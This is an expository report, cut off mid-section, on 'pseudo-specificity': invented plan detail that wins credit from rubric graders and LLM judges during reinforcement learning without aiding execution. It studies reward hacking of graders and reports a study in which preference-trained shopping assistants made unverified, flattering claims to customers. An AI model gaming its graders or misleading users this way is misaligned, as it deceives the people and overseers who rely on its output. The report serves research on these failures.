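# Pseudo-specificity: plan detail that satisfies graders without guiding execution

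## Plans, graders and the demand for detail

Pseudo-specificity is detail in a plan that earns credit for being concrete but doesn't guide whoever carries the plan out. A plan here is a text, written before anyone acts, that sets out what to do, in what order and how. Pseudo-specificity becomes a risk when developers train a language model to write plans and use a grader's score of the text as the training signal. The name is a descriptive label, and most papers on the subject use the terms superfluous detail, verbosity or overoptimization instead.

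Suppose a shop's checkout service normally responds in a fifth of a second, but since Tuesday it has taken two seconds. An engineer asks a model for a plan to find the cause. Here are two invented answers.

> Plan A. Look into the slowdown, find the bottleneck, fix it, and monitor the service afterwards.

> Plan B. Open the Grafana latency dashboard at 15-second resolution and flag every endpoint whose 95th-percentile response time exceeds 437 ms. Collect traces in Jaeger at a 12.5% sampling rate. Rank candidate causes in a weighted severity matrix (cut-off 0.82), fix the top-ranked cause, and monitor in Prometheus for 36 hours.

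Plan B's details don't help an engineer decide what to do, even though it names real monitoring tools (Grafana, Jaeger and Prometheus) and looks like the work of someone who knows the system. An engineer following Plan A would have opened the latency dashboard and the traces anyway. The exact threshold of 437 ms makes no difference, because an endpoint that takes two seconds would also exceed 400 or 900 ms. The criteria in the severity matrix are left undefined. Plan B has no instruction like "compare database query times from before and after Tuesday's release, and leave the database alone if they match", which is duller but would change what the engineer does in the next hour.

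### Rewarding the plan and rewarding the result

The planner is the model that writes the plan. The executor carries it out, and may be another model, a person, or the same planner later on. The grader is whatever scores the plan. In *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen et al., 2025), a single model is both planner and executor. It writes a list of steps, takes an action, observes the result, and revises the remaining steps before acting again.

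A developer can reward the plan, the result, or both. Lu and colleagues reward both in the second stage of their training. Another language model gives each plan one to five points for correctness, for executability and for "standardization", which means a consistent format. The same model gives the whole run two points if the executor accomplished the task efficiently, one if it succeeded with detours and none if it failed. The final stage drops the plan score and keeps only the result and a format check. In the slow checkout example, Plans A and B would probably tie if the reward depended on whether the service became fast again, but Plan B would clearly score higher if the reward depended on the plan's text.

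Researchers reward the plan itself mostly because a bad result does not show where the fault lies. Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026), who train a planner for long research reports in *DecomposeR*, point out that a low score for the final answer could mean a weak plan that the executor followed faithfully or a strong plan that it executed badly. Their planner's reward therefore never depends on the answer. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (2025) similarly replaces the reward for a correct final answer with one for complete use of tools, on the grounds that this signal is simpler and more reliable. Both choices are reasonable engineering, but they mean that the planner's reward no longer directly measures whether the plan helped anyone.

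### How a grader arrives at a number

Developers build a reward model out of comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the usual recipe: take a prompt and two answers, ask raters which answer they prefer, and fit a scoring function $r$ under which the preferred answers tend to score higher. The Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

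A lead of one point thus corresponds to a 73% chance that a rater prefers A, and a lead of two points to 88%. The output is a single number per text, which combines several qualities. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from an online course on training with human feedback, lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among them. If raters liked a plan because it sounded competent, the number reflects that too.

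An LLM judge needs no training of its own. The developer writes a prompt describing what to look for, adds the plan, and takes the model's reply as the score. In *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, Wang and Zhang (2026) train a model to write a short analysis of a mathematics problem, called a "preplan", before it writes its plan. Their judge receives the problem, preplan and plan, and replies with a single whole number from 1 to 5 rating how well the plan follows the preplan.

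A rubric breaks the judgment into a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define the score as a weighted sum over the criteria, and allow an LLM judge, a verifier or a reward model to do the checking. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study, a language model gives a yes-or-no verdict $g_k$ (1 or 0) on each criterion, which carries a weight $w_k$. When all the weights are positive, the score is

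$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A rubric for the slow service might have three criteria: the plan gives a way to locate the slow component (weight 5), includes a fallback if the first suspicion proves wrong (weight 3), and names specific tools and thresholds (weight 2). Plan B meets the first and third criteria and scores 7 out of 10. Under a strict grader, Plan A meets none and scores 0. Rubrics can also include criteria with negative weights, which describe faults and add to the score when the fault is absent. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes both this item-by-item method and a looser one in which the judge receives the whole list and returns one overall score.

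Shan and Shao prefer rubrics to ordinary reward models because a person can read the criteria and see why a text scored as it did. This is a real advantage, but the score still doesn't measure how useful the plan is, and Mahmoud and colleagues insist that it remains a proxy. Some graders are cruder. In DecomposeR, part of the planner's reward comes from the similarity between the embedding of each rubric item (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and the embedding of the closest field in the plan, so a field earns that credit by resembling the criterion.

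### From scores to training

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to update the planner. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that many of these studies use, the planner writes several plans for the same task and the grader scores each one. A plan's "advantage" is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four plans score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation 0.15, so the best plan gets an advantage of about +1.67 and the worst gets −1. The update makes the text of above-average plans more likely and that of below-average plans less likely, and the cycle repeats over thousands of tasks. *PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that operate apps through the screen, notes that when an implementation applies one advantage to the whole response, a correct plan is penalized for a botched action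 in the same response. Padding in an above-average plan is likewise reinforced along with the rest of the text.

Overoptimization is training past the point where a rising score from the training grader still means better work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced the term in this sense and connected it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Collecting enough human preferences for a careful measurement was too expensive, so the experiments used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. The researchers trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimized against the second model, and tracked the gold score. In course slides, Lambert says the true objective typically improves early in training and then gets worse. A low-cost way to check for this decline is to score the same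 texts with a held-out grader, usually a stronger one, that takes no part in training.

### Why designers ask for detail

A plan's content affects how well an executor performs. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent on software issues. The standard plan helped the agent resolve more issues, while a subpar plan was worse than no plan. Developers therefore want executors to follow good plans, and several reward them for doing so. Lu and colleagues give an action two points if it fully complies with the current step, one if it partially complies and none otherwise. *Plan Before Search* (2026) scores the word overlap between the plan and the agent's later reasoning, and gives full credit above a threshold to discourage word-for-word copying of the plan.

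A reward for following the plan is useless if the plan is vague. Almost any sequence of actions counts as looking into a slowdown, finding the bottleneck and fixing it, so an executor working from Plan A earns the reward almost whatever it does. Worse, when one model is both planner and executor, writing vague plans is the easiest way for it to get a high score.

Researchers who measure plan-following know that a high score is little evidence of a good plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the judge's prompt excludes both the quality of the plan and the success of the task, because an agent may follow a poor plan faithfully. That is right for measurement, but plan-following would be inadequate as the only training signal. Cai and colleagues describe how a model can raise the agreement between plan and action by adapting the plan to justify a wrong action.

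In formal verification, a specification states what a program must guarantee, and software checks whether the program does so. The counterpart of a vague plan is the specification "ensures true", which holds for every program and therefore gives no information about any of them. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains a model to write specifications, reports that an empty specification that passes the check can score higher than a meaningful attempt that fails it, so the model may learn to write empty ones. To prevent this, *SpecRL* gives such trivial specifications a reward of zero.

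Vagueness in a prose plan has no fixed form like "ensures true" that designers can search for, so they add a written specificity requirement, a criterion that rewards concrete detail and penalizes vagueness. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. Their grading guidelines included "Detailed specific solution", partly because earlier work had found model-written research ideas to be vague.

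The requirement is meant to help the executor, but the grader applies it to the plan's text. Plan B would pass, and an executor could then check off Grafana, Jaeger and Prometheus, get full marks for following the plan, and be no closer to finding the cause of the slowdown. Wang and Zhang are stricter and tell their judge to give only 2 out of 5 to a plan that "would look largely the same even under a different preplan". Adding tools and thresholds doesn't satisfy this criterion, because the plan has to depend on the preplan.

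### Why graders score plans that nobody has carried out

Some plans can be checked mechanically. In classical planning, researchers describe a task in a formal language, PDDL, and the description lists every available action with its preconditions and effects. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), a program validates each plan that the model writes, so impressive wording does not raise the reward. A valid plan that reaches the goal earns 1.0, a well-formed plan that misses the goal earns 0.1, a plan that fails because an action's preconditions do not hold earns −0.1, and syntax errors and other failures earn zero.

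Prose plans about the real world have no such validator, and trying them out is slow and expensive. GRPO adds to the problem because it needs several attempts at every task. Lu and colleagues trained on 5,725 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 91,600 runs for one pass through the data. They had a language model simulate the environment, even though their tasks included the word game Wordle. Goel and colleagues, who study research plans, write that faithful simulators are infeasible in fields such as medicine, and that real-world trial and error raises ethical concerns when plans from early in training are flawed. The checkout service has the same difficulty on a small scale, because no shop would let a half-trained model try 16 different fixes on the system that takes its customers' payments.

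A grader that reads the plan costs a fraction of this and returns a score before anyone works on the service, but it can't observe that the severity matrix was never useful.

### The argument in four premises

The case that graded training produces pseudo-specific plans rests on four premises.

1. Graders favour the look of detail. Of two equally useful plans, the one with more names, numbers and steps tends to score higher.
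2. Graders seldom check the detail, either against the facts or against what the executor needs.
3. Invented detail is cheaper to produce than sound detail.
4. Training finds the cheaper kind among the sampled plans and makes it more common.

This can happen without the model intending to deceive. Plans that a model samples for the same task differ by chance in how much detail they contain and where it comes from. The planner has to know or work out how the checkout service normally behaves to write a useful latency threshold for it, but it can write "437 ms" simply out of a habit of putting thresholds into plans. If graders give both the same credit, training favors the habit, because the planner can apply it to every task.

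Mahmoud and colleagues report something close to this pattern in answers to medical and scientific questions. Even with a strong grader in training, the answers improved mostly in completeness and on criteria that a text can meet by including something. Judges who worked without the rubric found the answers less factually correct and less concise than before. The evidence is correlational and comes from answers rather than plans.

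The argument can also fail. A grader with access to the service's records could reject a made-up threshold. Where the task description supplies all the relevant facts, sound detail may be no harder to produce than invented detail. Because overoptimization begins only after a period of real improvement, a developer who stops training early enough may get more useful plans with little padding.

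## When a plan detail constrains execution

A detail's exactness doesn't show whether it helps the executor. Plan B's threshold of 437 ms rules out almost nothing the executor might do. The instruction to compare database query times is less exact, but it rules out starting with a rewrite of the queries. Specificity can therefore be defined by how much a detail rules out.

### Measuring what a detail rules out

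Call any complete way of carrying out a task an execution. Let $A(P)$ be the set of executions that plan $P$ allows, and give each one a weight: the probability that the executor would have chosen it anyway. Write $w(A(P))$ for the total weight of the set. Adding a detail $d$ to the plan leaves either a smaller set, $A(P+d)$, or the same one. The constraint that $d$ adds, in bits, is

$$c(d \mid P) = -\log_2 \frac{w(A(P+d))}{w(A(P))}$$

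A detail that halves what the plan allows adds one bit, and a detail that leaves a quarter adds two. If everything survives, the detail adds zero bits. Its value is a separate quantity, the change it makes to the expected chance of success:

$$v(d \mid P) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid P+d) - \Pr(\text{success} \mid P)$$

"Expected" means averaged over whatever is still unknown when the planner writes the plan. Both formulas assume the executor obeys the plan and chooses among the remaining executions in the same proportions as before.

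This formalization is the report's own, but the idea behind it is old. Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, holds that a theory makes assertions only about the observations it forbids. When scientists rescue a threatened theory with an extra hypothesis, he accepts the addition only if the enlarged theory "prohibits more" than the old one. He faults Fitzgerald and Lorentz's suggestion that moving bodies contract because, in his view, it restored the agreement between theory and the Michelson–Morley experiment but had no testable consequence of its own. A detail that leaves $A(P)$ unchanged has the same defect, because it lengthens the plan without forbidding anything new.

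In 1952, the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap measured how much a sentence excludes. They defined a sentence's content as the set of possible worlds in which it is false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) explains, and measured its information as $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the sentence is true before considering any evidence. This is the formula for $c$, with executions in place of worlds and the plan so far taken as given. The logarithm makes independent pieces of information add up. If one detail leaves a quarter of the executions and an independent detail leaves half, together they leave an eighth, which is 2 + 1 = 3 bits. The excluded shares can't be added this way, because three quarters plus a half is more than the whole.

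The extreme cases of Bar-Hillel and Carnap's theory also apply to plans. A tautology excludes no possible world, so it carries zero information, as does the step "continue with the next step when ready". A contradiction excludes every world, so its information is infinite. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this result and called such a sentence "too informative to be true", which has left many philosophers unsatisfied. The result is less strange for plans, because an executor cannot comply with a plan that contradicts itself. A plan can therefore carry many bits of information without being a good plan.

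Value therefore needs its own formula. Bar-Hillel and Carnap explicitly set aside whether information was true or useful. Popper could treat forbidding more as an improvement in a theory, because it makes the theory easier to test. But a prohibition in a plan helps an executor only if the executions it rules out are, on average, worse than the ones it still allows.

### An example with 64 executions

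A company wants to predict which of its subscribers will cancel next month. Its analyst still has four choices to make:

- which data to test the model on (the last three months, the first three months, a random sample of customers, or a random sample of all records);
- how high the predicted probability must be before the model flags a customer (0.5 or 0.62);
- which of four sets of customer attributes to use;
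- whether to present the results as a document or as slides.

That makes 4 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 64 equally likely executions. The project has one machine-learning library, already installed at a fixed version, so every execution uses the same one.

Success means the model meets the company's accuracy target in use. The company will apply the model to future months, so a test on the most recent months comes closest to actual use. An analyst who runs this test is more likely to notice a failing model in time to fix it. Suppose the chance of success is 70% with this test and 40% with any other. The average chance of success across all 64 executions is then 47.5%.

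| Detail added to the plan | Executions left | Constraint | Change in expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the last three months of data | 16 | 2 bits | +22.5 points |
| Use the installed library | 64 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Flag customers above 0.62 (no reason given) | 32 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Present the results as slides | 32 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Test on a random sample of all records | 16 | 2 bits | −7.5 points |

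The two test instructions constrain the analyst equally, and one of them does harm.

The cut-off does affect the outcome. Suppose the right cut-off raises the chance of success by 10 points and the wrong one lowers it by 10. Nobody knows yet which is right, and the plan gives no reason for 0.62, so the expected gain from specifying 0.62 is zero. Instead of a number, the plan could have said "choose the cut-off that would have cost the company least last year". This instruction also leaves 32 executions and adds 1 bit, but its expected gain is 10 points if last year's data do reveal the better cut-off.

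The figures depend on the analyst. One who tests on the latest data nine times out of ten without being told gets only 0.15 bits from the first instruction, and a gain of 3 points. For a newcomer who would do so one time in sixteen, the same instruction adds 4 bits and 28 points. A grader with only the text of the plan can't work out either figure without some picture of the person or model that will carry it out. A developer whose executor is a model can estimate the constraint directly by running the executor a hundred times without the instruction and counting the runs that comply with it by chance. If 25 do, the instruction adds 2 bits.

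### Inert, ungrounded and irrelevant detail

Pseudo-specific detail gets credit for being specific but adds nothing to the expected chance of success. Under the two formulas, this can happen in only three ways. The detail is inert if it rules out no executions. It is irrelevant if it rules out some executions but the choice it settles doesn't affect the goal. It is ungrounded if that choice does affect the goal but nothing supports the option specified in the plan.

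The library in the subscriber example does not constrain execution. Repeating a detail adds no constraint either, because the second mention rules out nothing that the first left open. Adjectives such as "robust" and "scalable" usually don't constrain execution, because an executor can apply them to whatever it was already going to build.

The 0.62 cut-off is ungrounded. Whether a detail is inert or ungrounded can depend on the facts. Plan B's 437 ms threshold is inert when the slow endpoints take two seconds. If they took between 300 and 600 ms, the threshold would determine which ones the engineer examined, and it would be ungrounded because the plan gives no reason to choose 437 over 350.

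A detail is ungrounded if it has no basis in the task, the known facts or the plan's own steps. A detail may have a basis that the plan doesn't state. For example, an engineer who knows the service might write 437 ms because it was last month's 95th percentile, without explaining it because colleagues would recognize the figure. When a reader has only the text, as is often the case with a model's plan, a missing reason is evidence, but not proof, that the detail is ungrounded.

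The instruction to present the model in slides excludes half of the executions, but it is irrelevant to the goal because the model predicts cancellations equally well either way. It would be relevant if the managers could only approve a model presented in slides. Some arbitrary choices are also worth specifying for consistency, for example when two teams need to make the same choice.

This list leaves out "uncheckable" because whether a grader can check a detail depends on what the grader has access to. Checkability affects what a grader is likely to reward, but it doesn't determine what the detail does for the executor. An invented threshold such as 437 ms is hard for a grader to refute, but a grader with last month's latency records could test it, even though the plan and the service would be the same. "The payment provider slows us down after 300 requests a minute" may be true and decisive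 for an engineer, while a grader without the provider's contract can't confirm it. Anyone can look up whether Grafana exists, but naming it changes nothing for a team that already uses it.

### What DocRefine would tell an engineer

Goel and colleagues print a long plan by the model that they trained on rubric scores, and the distinctions can be tried out on it. The task concerned tool documentation, the instructions from which a language model learns how to call a piece of software. The planner had to design an automated system that corrects this documentation by observing how language models succeed and fail with the tools. It called its system DocRefine. (Three other plans in the same appendix have that name, one of them by Grok 4.)

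A good deal of the plan would guide an engineer. DocRefine sets up a small language model as a "usage simulator", which makes up tool calls, runs them and records what happens. This rules out the simpler design of waiting for real calls and reading the logs, which the model that wrote the plan had proposed before its training. Gemini 2.5 Pro gives a good reason to rule it out in a comment on the earlier plan. If a feature's documentation is so poor that no model ever tries the feature, the logs will never contain a failure to learn from.

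DocRefine also lists six things to record for every simulated call: the prompt, the input, the output, the status, any error, and the model's own interpretation of the outcome. Most engineers would log the input and the error without being told, but they might well leave out the interpretation, which is the field most likely to show that the model misread the documentation. The plan keeps a copy of the documentation for each version of a tool and repeats the whole process when the tool's inputs or outputs change. It also gives an example of when to flag a section of the documentation: 70% of the failures in parsing JSON, a common data format, come from malformed nested arrays, and the documentation specifies only "valid JSON". The 70% is invented, but the plan presents it as an example, and it shows an engineer what kind of section to flag.

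DocRefine's numerical rules are weaker. It accepts a rewritten passage only if "confidence" exceeds 0.85 and the passage improves by more than 10% on two measures, one of which is a similarity score based on inputs that worked. The plan never defines confidence, so the engineer could pick a score that is nearly always above 0.9, in which case the cut-off would let almost everything through, or one that never reaches 0.8, in which case it would block everything.

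If an engineer implemented the ungrounded 10% rule as written, it would have a harmful side effect that the plan doesn't mention. The rule uses cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1. A passage that already scores 0.92 would need to reach about 1.01, so the system could never revise it, however misleading it was in other respects.

DocRefine then sends 5% of new calls to the revised documentation, and adopts the revision if success improves by more than 5% with a p-value below 0.05. Trying a revision on a small share of calls first is sensible, since a bad one then affects few users, but whether 5% is the right share depends on how much traffic a tool gets.

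Suppose calls to a tool succeed 70% of the time and a revision raises this to 75%. By a standard calculation, the engineer needs about 620 calls on the new version for an 80% chance of reaching that p-value. At a 5% share, a tool with 100,000 calls a day reaches that number in about three hours. A tool with 100 calls a day takes about four months, by which time its documentation may have changed again. The p-value at least follows a convention. Instead of fixing the share, the plan could have told the engineer to set it for each tool so that each test finishes within a week.

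The plan also names five pieces of software, four of them introduced with "e.g.": the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN, the messaging system Kafka, and the monitoring tools Prometheus and Grafana. Strictly speaking, these four exclude nothing, because an example leaves the alternatives open. The formula is a little too strict here, since a suggestion can change what an executor does without forbidding anything. HDBSCAN may be such a suggestion, because it labels points that fit no cluster as outliers, which suits a search for unusual behaviour. An engineer who didn't know the algorithm could benefit from the tip, though the plan doesn't give that reason. For messaging and monitoring, most engineers would use whatever their company already runs.

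DocRefine requires the fifth, Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, and a separate Kubernetes "pod", or running unit, for every tool, each with its own DocRefine agent. This constrains execution, but it is probably a bad choice. The task called for a system that could take on many tools without using much more computing power, and with one agent per tool, the computing power needed grows with the number of tools. The plan describes its components as "lightweight" four times, but the word doesn't rule out any design because the plan sets no limit on memory or computing time.

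### What the judges wrote about it

Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded both plans against the same ten-item rubric. An item counts as satisfied only if the judge finds that the relevant part of the plan violates none of seven general guidelines, including a specificity requirement for "fully specified details on HOW to implement it". The earlier plan satisfied four items according to Claude and two according to each of the others. DocRefine satisfied six according to Claude and five according to each of the others. Goel and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to DocRefine's greater detail, which convinced the graders. This single example doesn't show how often graders respond this way.

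Some of the extra credit went to detail that constrains execution. For example, one item requires a trial-and-error method. All three judges failed the earlier plan on it and passed DocRefine, each citing the usage simulator.

The judges also gave credit for software names. On the item that requires full automation, Claude's comment cites Kubernetes and Kafka, GPT-5-Thinking's mentions "specific infrastructure choices", and Gemini's calls the same details a "credible and specific path" to automation. The loop is automatic because no step waits for a person, which would also be true of a scheduled script on one machine. Gemini's comment also credits DocRefine for the plan's own claim that it needs "no human annotation", although the grading prompt warns judges against accepting such claims.

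The earlier plan had made the same claim while relying on a classifier trained on human-annotated edits. This is a practical case of Bar-Hillel and Carnap's contradiction, since no engineer can build that classifier without human annotation. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini both noticed the conflict and marked the item as failed, while Claude marked it as passed with no violation.

The judges disagreed most about an item on complex parameter ranges and combinations. Claude passed DocRefine, citing the HDBSCAN clustering, the list of recorded fields and the JSON example. The other two judges failed it because nothing in the plan makes the simulator try unusual combinations of inputs. They have the better argument. Clustering only sorts calls that the simulator has already made, so it can't add the combinations this item requires.

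All three judges failed DocRefine on the items about diverse exploration and scalability. GPT-5-Thinking listed exploration techniques that the plan could have used, such as fuzzing, which means feeding a program many random or malformed inputs. Gemini's comment on scalability singles out the cost of a dedicated pod with a model for every tool.

Item 8 asks for a rule that stops the revisions once successive versions of the documentation barely differ, and neither plan has one. Claude recorded four violations for the earlier plan, including one of the specificity requirement. It recorded only one for DocRefine, for the missing comparison between versions, and cited the plan's acceptance thresholds (the 0.85, the 10% and the p-value) as protection against overfitting. Gemini also recorded a specificity violation for the earlier plan and none for DocRefine. GPT-5-Thinking recorded one for both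 plans, on the grounds that DocRefine still gave no explicit stopping rule.

One violation fails an item, so the thresholds earned DocRefine no point here from any judge. Two of the three judges still accepted them as specific answers to a question the thresholds don't answer. A judge could also have objected to the numbers themselves under another guideline, which covers whether each part of the plan is well justified. But no judge questioned where 0.85, 10% or 5% came from in any of the thirty comments on DocRefine.

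## Cases that resemble pseudo-specificity

A plan for the subscriber model might include "use random seed 42". There is no reason to prefer 42 to 43, so the number looks pseudo-specific, but an analyst has to use some seed to train the model. Several kinds of detail are hard to classify under the definition in this way.

### Arbitrary choices and conventions

A seed determines the sequence of random numbers that the training software uses. With the same seed, data and software, a colleague can usually reproduce the result. Fixing the seed in advance also stops the analyst from training twenty models with different seeds and reporting the best one. If accuracy varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of one point, the best of twenty will beat the average by nearly two points without being a better model. An instruction to fix a seed before training and record it therefore constrains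 the work, but specifying 42 as the seed adds nothing useful. Including the number is not a fault in the plan, because someone had to pick one, but a grader who gives extra credit for it is rewarding pseudo-specificity.

A first learning rate is different because it affects the outcome by controlling how far each training update moves the model's parameters. "Start at 0.001, and divide by ten if the error rises in the first 200 steps" is a constraining detail even if 0.001 is a guess, because the plan includes a condition for revising it. "Use 0.00137 throughout" is ungrounded if no pilot or precedent supports it.

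Conventions can have value even when every option is equally good. Suppose two developers write programs that exchange dates, and each picks one of four formats at random. They will match one time in four. A plan that names any one of the formats guarantees a match. "Agree on a format" works as well if the developers can talk to each other, but it's useless if they work separately. The named format is therefore a constraining detail, included to make the programs match rather than because that format is better than the others. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, observes that people often settle in advance on one of several equally attractive options, and that such plans guide their later conduct and coordinate their activities.

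### Details that are hard to confirm

Suppose the plan for the slow checkout service includes the step "if errors pass 2% after the fix, restore Monday's version". The fix has a 5% chance of going wrong, and in that case the step raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 80%. The step therefore adds three percentage points to the expected success rate, although the engineer doesn't use it in nineteen runs out of twenty. It constrains execution because its value depends on whether the fix fails, which the planner didn't know when writing it. A vague step such as "if problems arise, respond appropriately" wouldn't change what the engineer does in any run. A developer who estimates constraint by counting compliant runs would miss the rollback step's effect unless some of the fixes are made to fail deliberately.

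An expert's correct detail, such as a payment provider's limit of 300 requests a minute, isn't pseudo-specific just because the grader can't check it. The same figure is harder to classify when it comes from a planner that has never seen the provider's contract and happens to be right. It helps an engineer following the plan just as much this time, but only the expert would have written 500 if the contract had said 500, so the lucky guess is ungrounded. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt makes a similar point about counterfeits in *On Bullshit*, where he says that even a perfect copy is defective because of how it was made.

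An honest mistake can look like pseudo-specificity. Suppose an engineer sets a latency threshold of 437 ms from last month's records without noticing that they belong to another service. Her threshold may do more damage than an invented one, but it isn't pseudo-specificity, because it has a basis that she can name and a colleague can correct. Better records would fix her next plan but wouldn't help a planner that never consults records.

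Some details help a reviewer but not the executor. For example, a plan might say, "Restoring Monday's version takes the shop offline for four minutes and costs about $6,000 in sales." This doesn't change what the engineer does, but the manager needs it to decide whether to approve the restore. Such a detail is useful if it helps the manager decide correctly, including when the right decision is to refuse. "This is an industry-standard procedure" only makes the manager less likely to refuse. A grader is also a reviewer, so without this distinction any detail that raised the score would count as helpful.

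### When a plan should leave a choice open

Some of the best plans omit detail on purpose. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which organize a person's activity over time and with other people. According to a review of his later essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, he holds that a plan may start out sketchy, but the agent has to fill it in at the appropriate time with workable smaller plans. These must be compatible with one another and with the agent's beliefs about the world.

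An engineer can intend on Tuesday to fix the checkout service on Wednesday without yet knowing how, as long as she can work that out on Wednesday by comparing query times. "Raise the database connection limit to 200" sounds more complete, but following it would waste the morning if the payment provider turned out to be the cause of the problem.

Computer scientists built the same restraint into planning software and called it least commitment. In a standard example, block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The planner works back from the goal and adds two actions, "put B on C" and "put A on B", without ordering them. It orders them only after finding a conflict. Putting A on B covers B, and the robot can lift B only while nothing is on top of it, so the planner adds the constraint that B moves first. It can also delay choices about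 objects, such as where B comes from, until another part of the plan determines them.

The benefit is a smaller search. A planner that faces six options at each of ten choices may have to search about 60 million combinations. If postponement leaves three options at each choice, the number falls to about 59,000.

A finished plan of this kind may still leave the order of some actions open, but every order it allows reaches the goal. Plan A for the slow checkout ("find the bottleneck, fix it") lacks that guarantee, because most things an engineer might do under it would fail. An open choice is harmless if every option works, or if the plan specifies what will settle the choice and when.

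The case for committing early is also strong. Minton et al., in *Commitment Strategies in Planning*, compared a planner that leaves the order of actions open with one that fixes it, and showed that the first can be more efficient but isn't always. Veloso and Stone (1995), in *FLECS*, argue against the common belief that delaying commitment is the best strategy. They found that planners that commit eagerly solve a variety of problems more efficiently, particularly when it's hard to choose which action to use. Fixing the order lets a planner work out exactly what will be true after each step, and so which actions are possible next.

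People gain something similar from an early commitment. If the plan is to restart the service at 3 a.m. on Thursday rather than "at a quiet time", the payments team can point out that its nightly settlement runs at 3, or arrange for someone to be awake. A choice is worth fixing early when others will rely on it or could spot a mistake in it, and worth postponing when better information is on the way. A specificity requirement doesn't separate these situations, so a grader who applies it mechanically will prefer "raise the limit to 200" to "set the limit after Wednesday's comparison".

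### Vagueness, hallucination, overconfidence and bullshit

A sentence can be both vague and pseudo-specific, although the two seem like opposites. DocRefine sets an exact cut-off of 0.85 for "confidence" but does not define the term, which leaves an engineer unsure what to build.

Hallucination is false content, whereas pseudo-specific detail can be true. For example, a plan can name Grafana, a real program, without the name helping anyone carry out the plan. A made-up command is a hallucination regardless of how it is graded, and it is also pseudo-specific if it earns credit for being concrete.

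Overconfidence means expressing more certainty than one's accuracy justifies. It can occur without any detail, as in "This will definitely fix the slowdown", and ungrounded detail can be stated tentatively, as in "a cut-off of perhaps 0.62". *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asks a model separately how defensible its answer is and how likely the answer is to be correct, which a confident tone does not distinguish. A model that overrates its chance of being right is overconfident, which is a different problem from firmly defending an answer it considers unlikely to be correct.

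Frankfurt's notion of bullshit most closely resembles pseudo-specificity. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. Frankfurt's main example involves too much detail. Fania Pascal, who knew Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, told him after an operation that she felt like a run-over dog, and he replied in disgust that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt considers her description "excessively particular" because she knew that she felt bad but claimed to know more than that.

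He also writes that bullshit is unavoidable "whenever circumstances require someone to talk without knowing what he is talking ...". This fairly describes a planner that must give specifics without access to the service's records.

Still, pseudo-specificity differs from bullshit in that it depends on what a detail does for the executor and the score, rather than on the speaker's attitude to the truth. Plenty of bullshit is vague, and a detail can be true, and chosen for that reason, without helping anyone. Cova (2024) discusses a cartoon in which a diner orders "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and gets sardines in oil. Cova counts the name as bullshit even though it tracks the truth about the dish, which is a problem for Frankfurt's definition. Much of Plan B is similar, since the tools exist, the engineer could open them at the stated settings, and she would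 get what the plan describes.

### What preference training did to a shopping assistant

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure Frankfurt's indifference in language models before and after training on human preferences. In their main experiment, a simulated shop, an assistant saw a table of features for three products, while the customer saw only the prices and asked about one feature. The researchers set that feature to present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product, which gave 3,600 scenarios. They compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, with versions trained for immediate customer satisfaction.

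| Llama-3-8b claims that the feature is present | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The table doesn't specify it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature is absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the model was about seven times as likely to claim the feature when the product had it as when the product lacked it. After training, it was only 1.4 times as likely, so a customer could learn very little from the claim. Llama-2-7b changed similarly.

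Liang and colleagues also had a language model check the answers for four faults: empty rhetoric, weasel words, paltering (true statements that mislead) and unverified claims (confident assertions without evidence). Unverified claims rose by 55.6% in the shop. In one example, the table doesn't specify whether the cheapest microwave has a quick-start button. The model noted this before training, but after training it asserted that all three microwaves have the button and recommended the cheapest. More than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top satisfaction rating.

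An unverified claim did about as much harm to the customer's purchase after training as before, but such claims became more common, so the total damage grew. Paltering became more common and nearly twice as harmful.

To separate indifference from ignorance, the researchers estimated the model's belief $p$ that the product had the feature, using the probability it gave to "yes" in a multiple-choice question. They compared $p$ with the claim $y$ that the model made to the customer (1 for present, 0 for absent):

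$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

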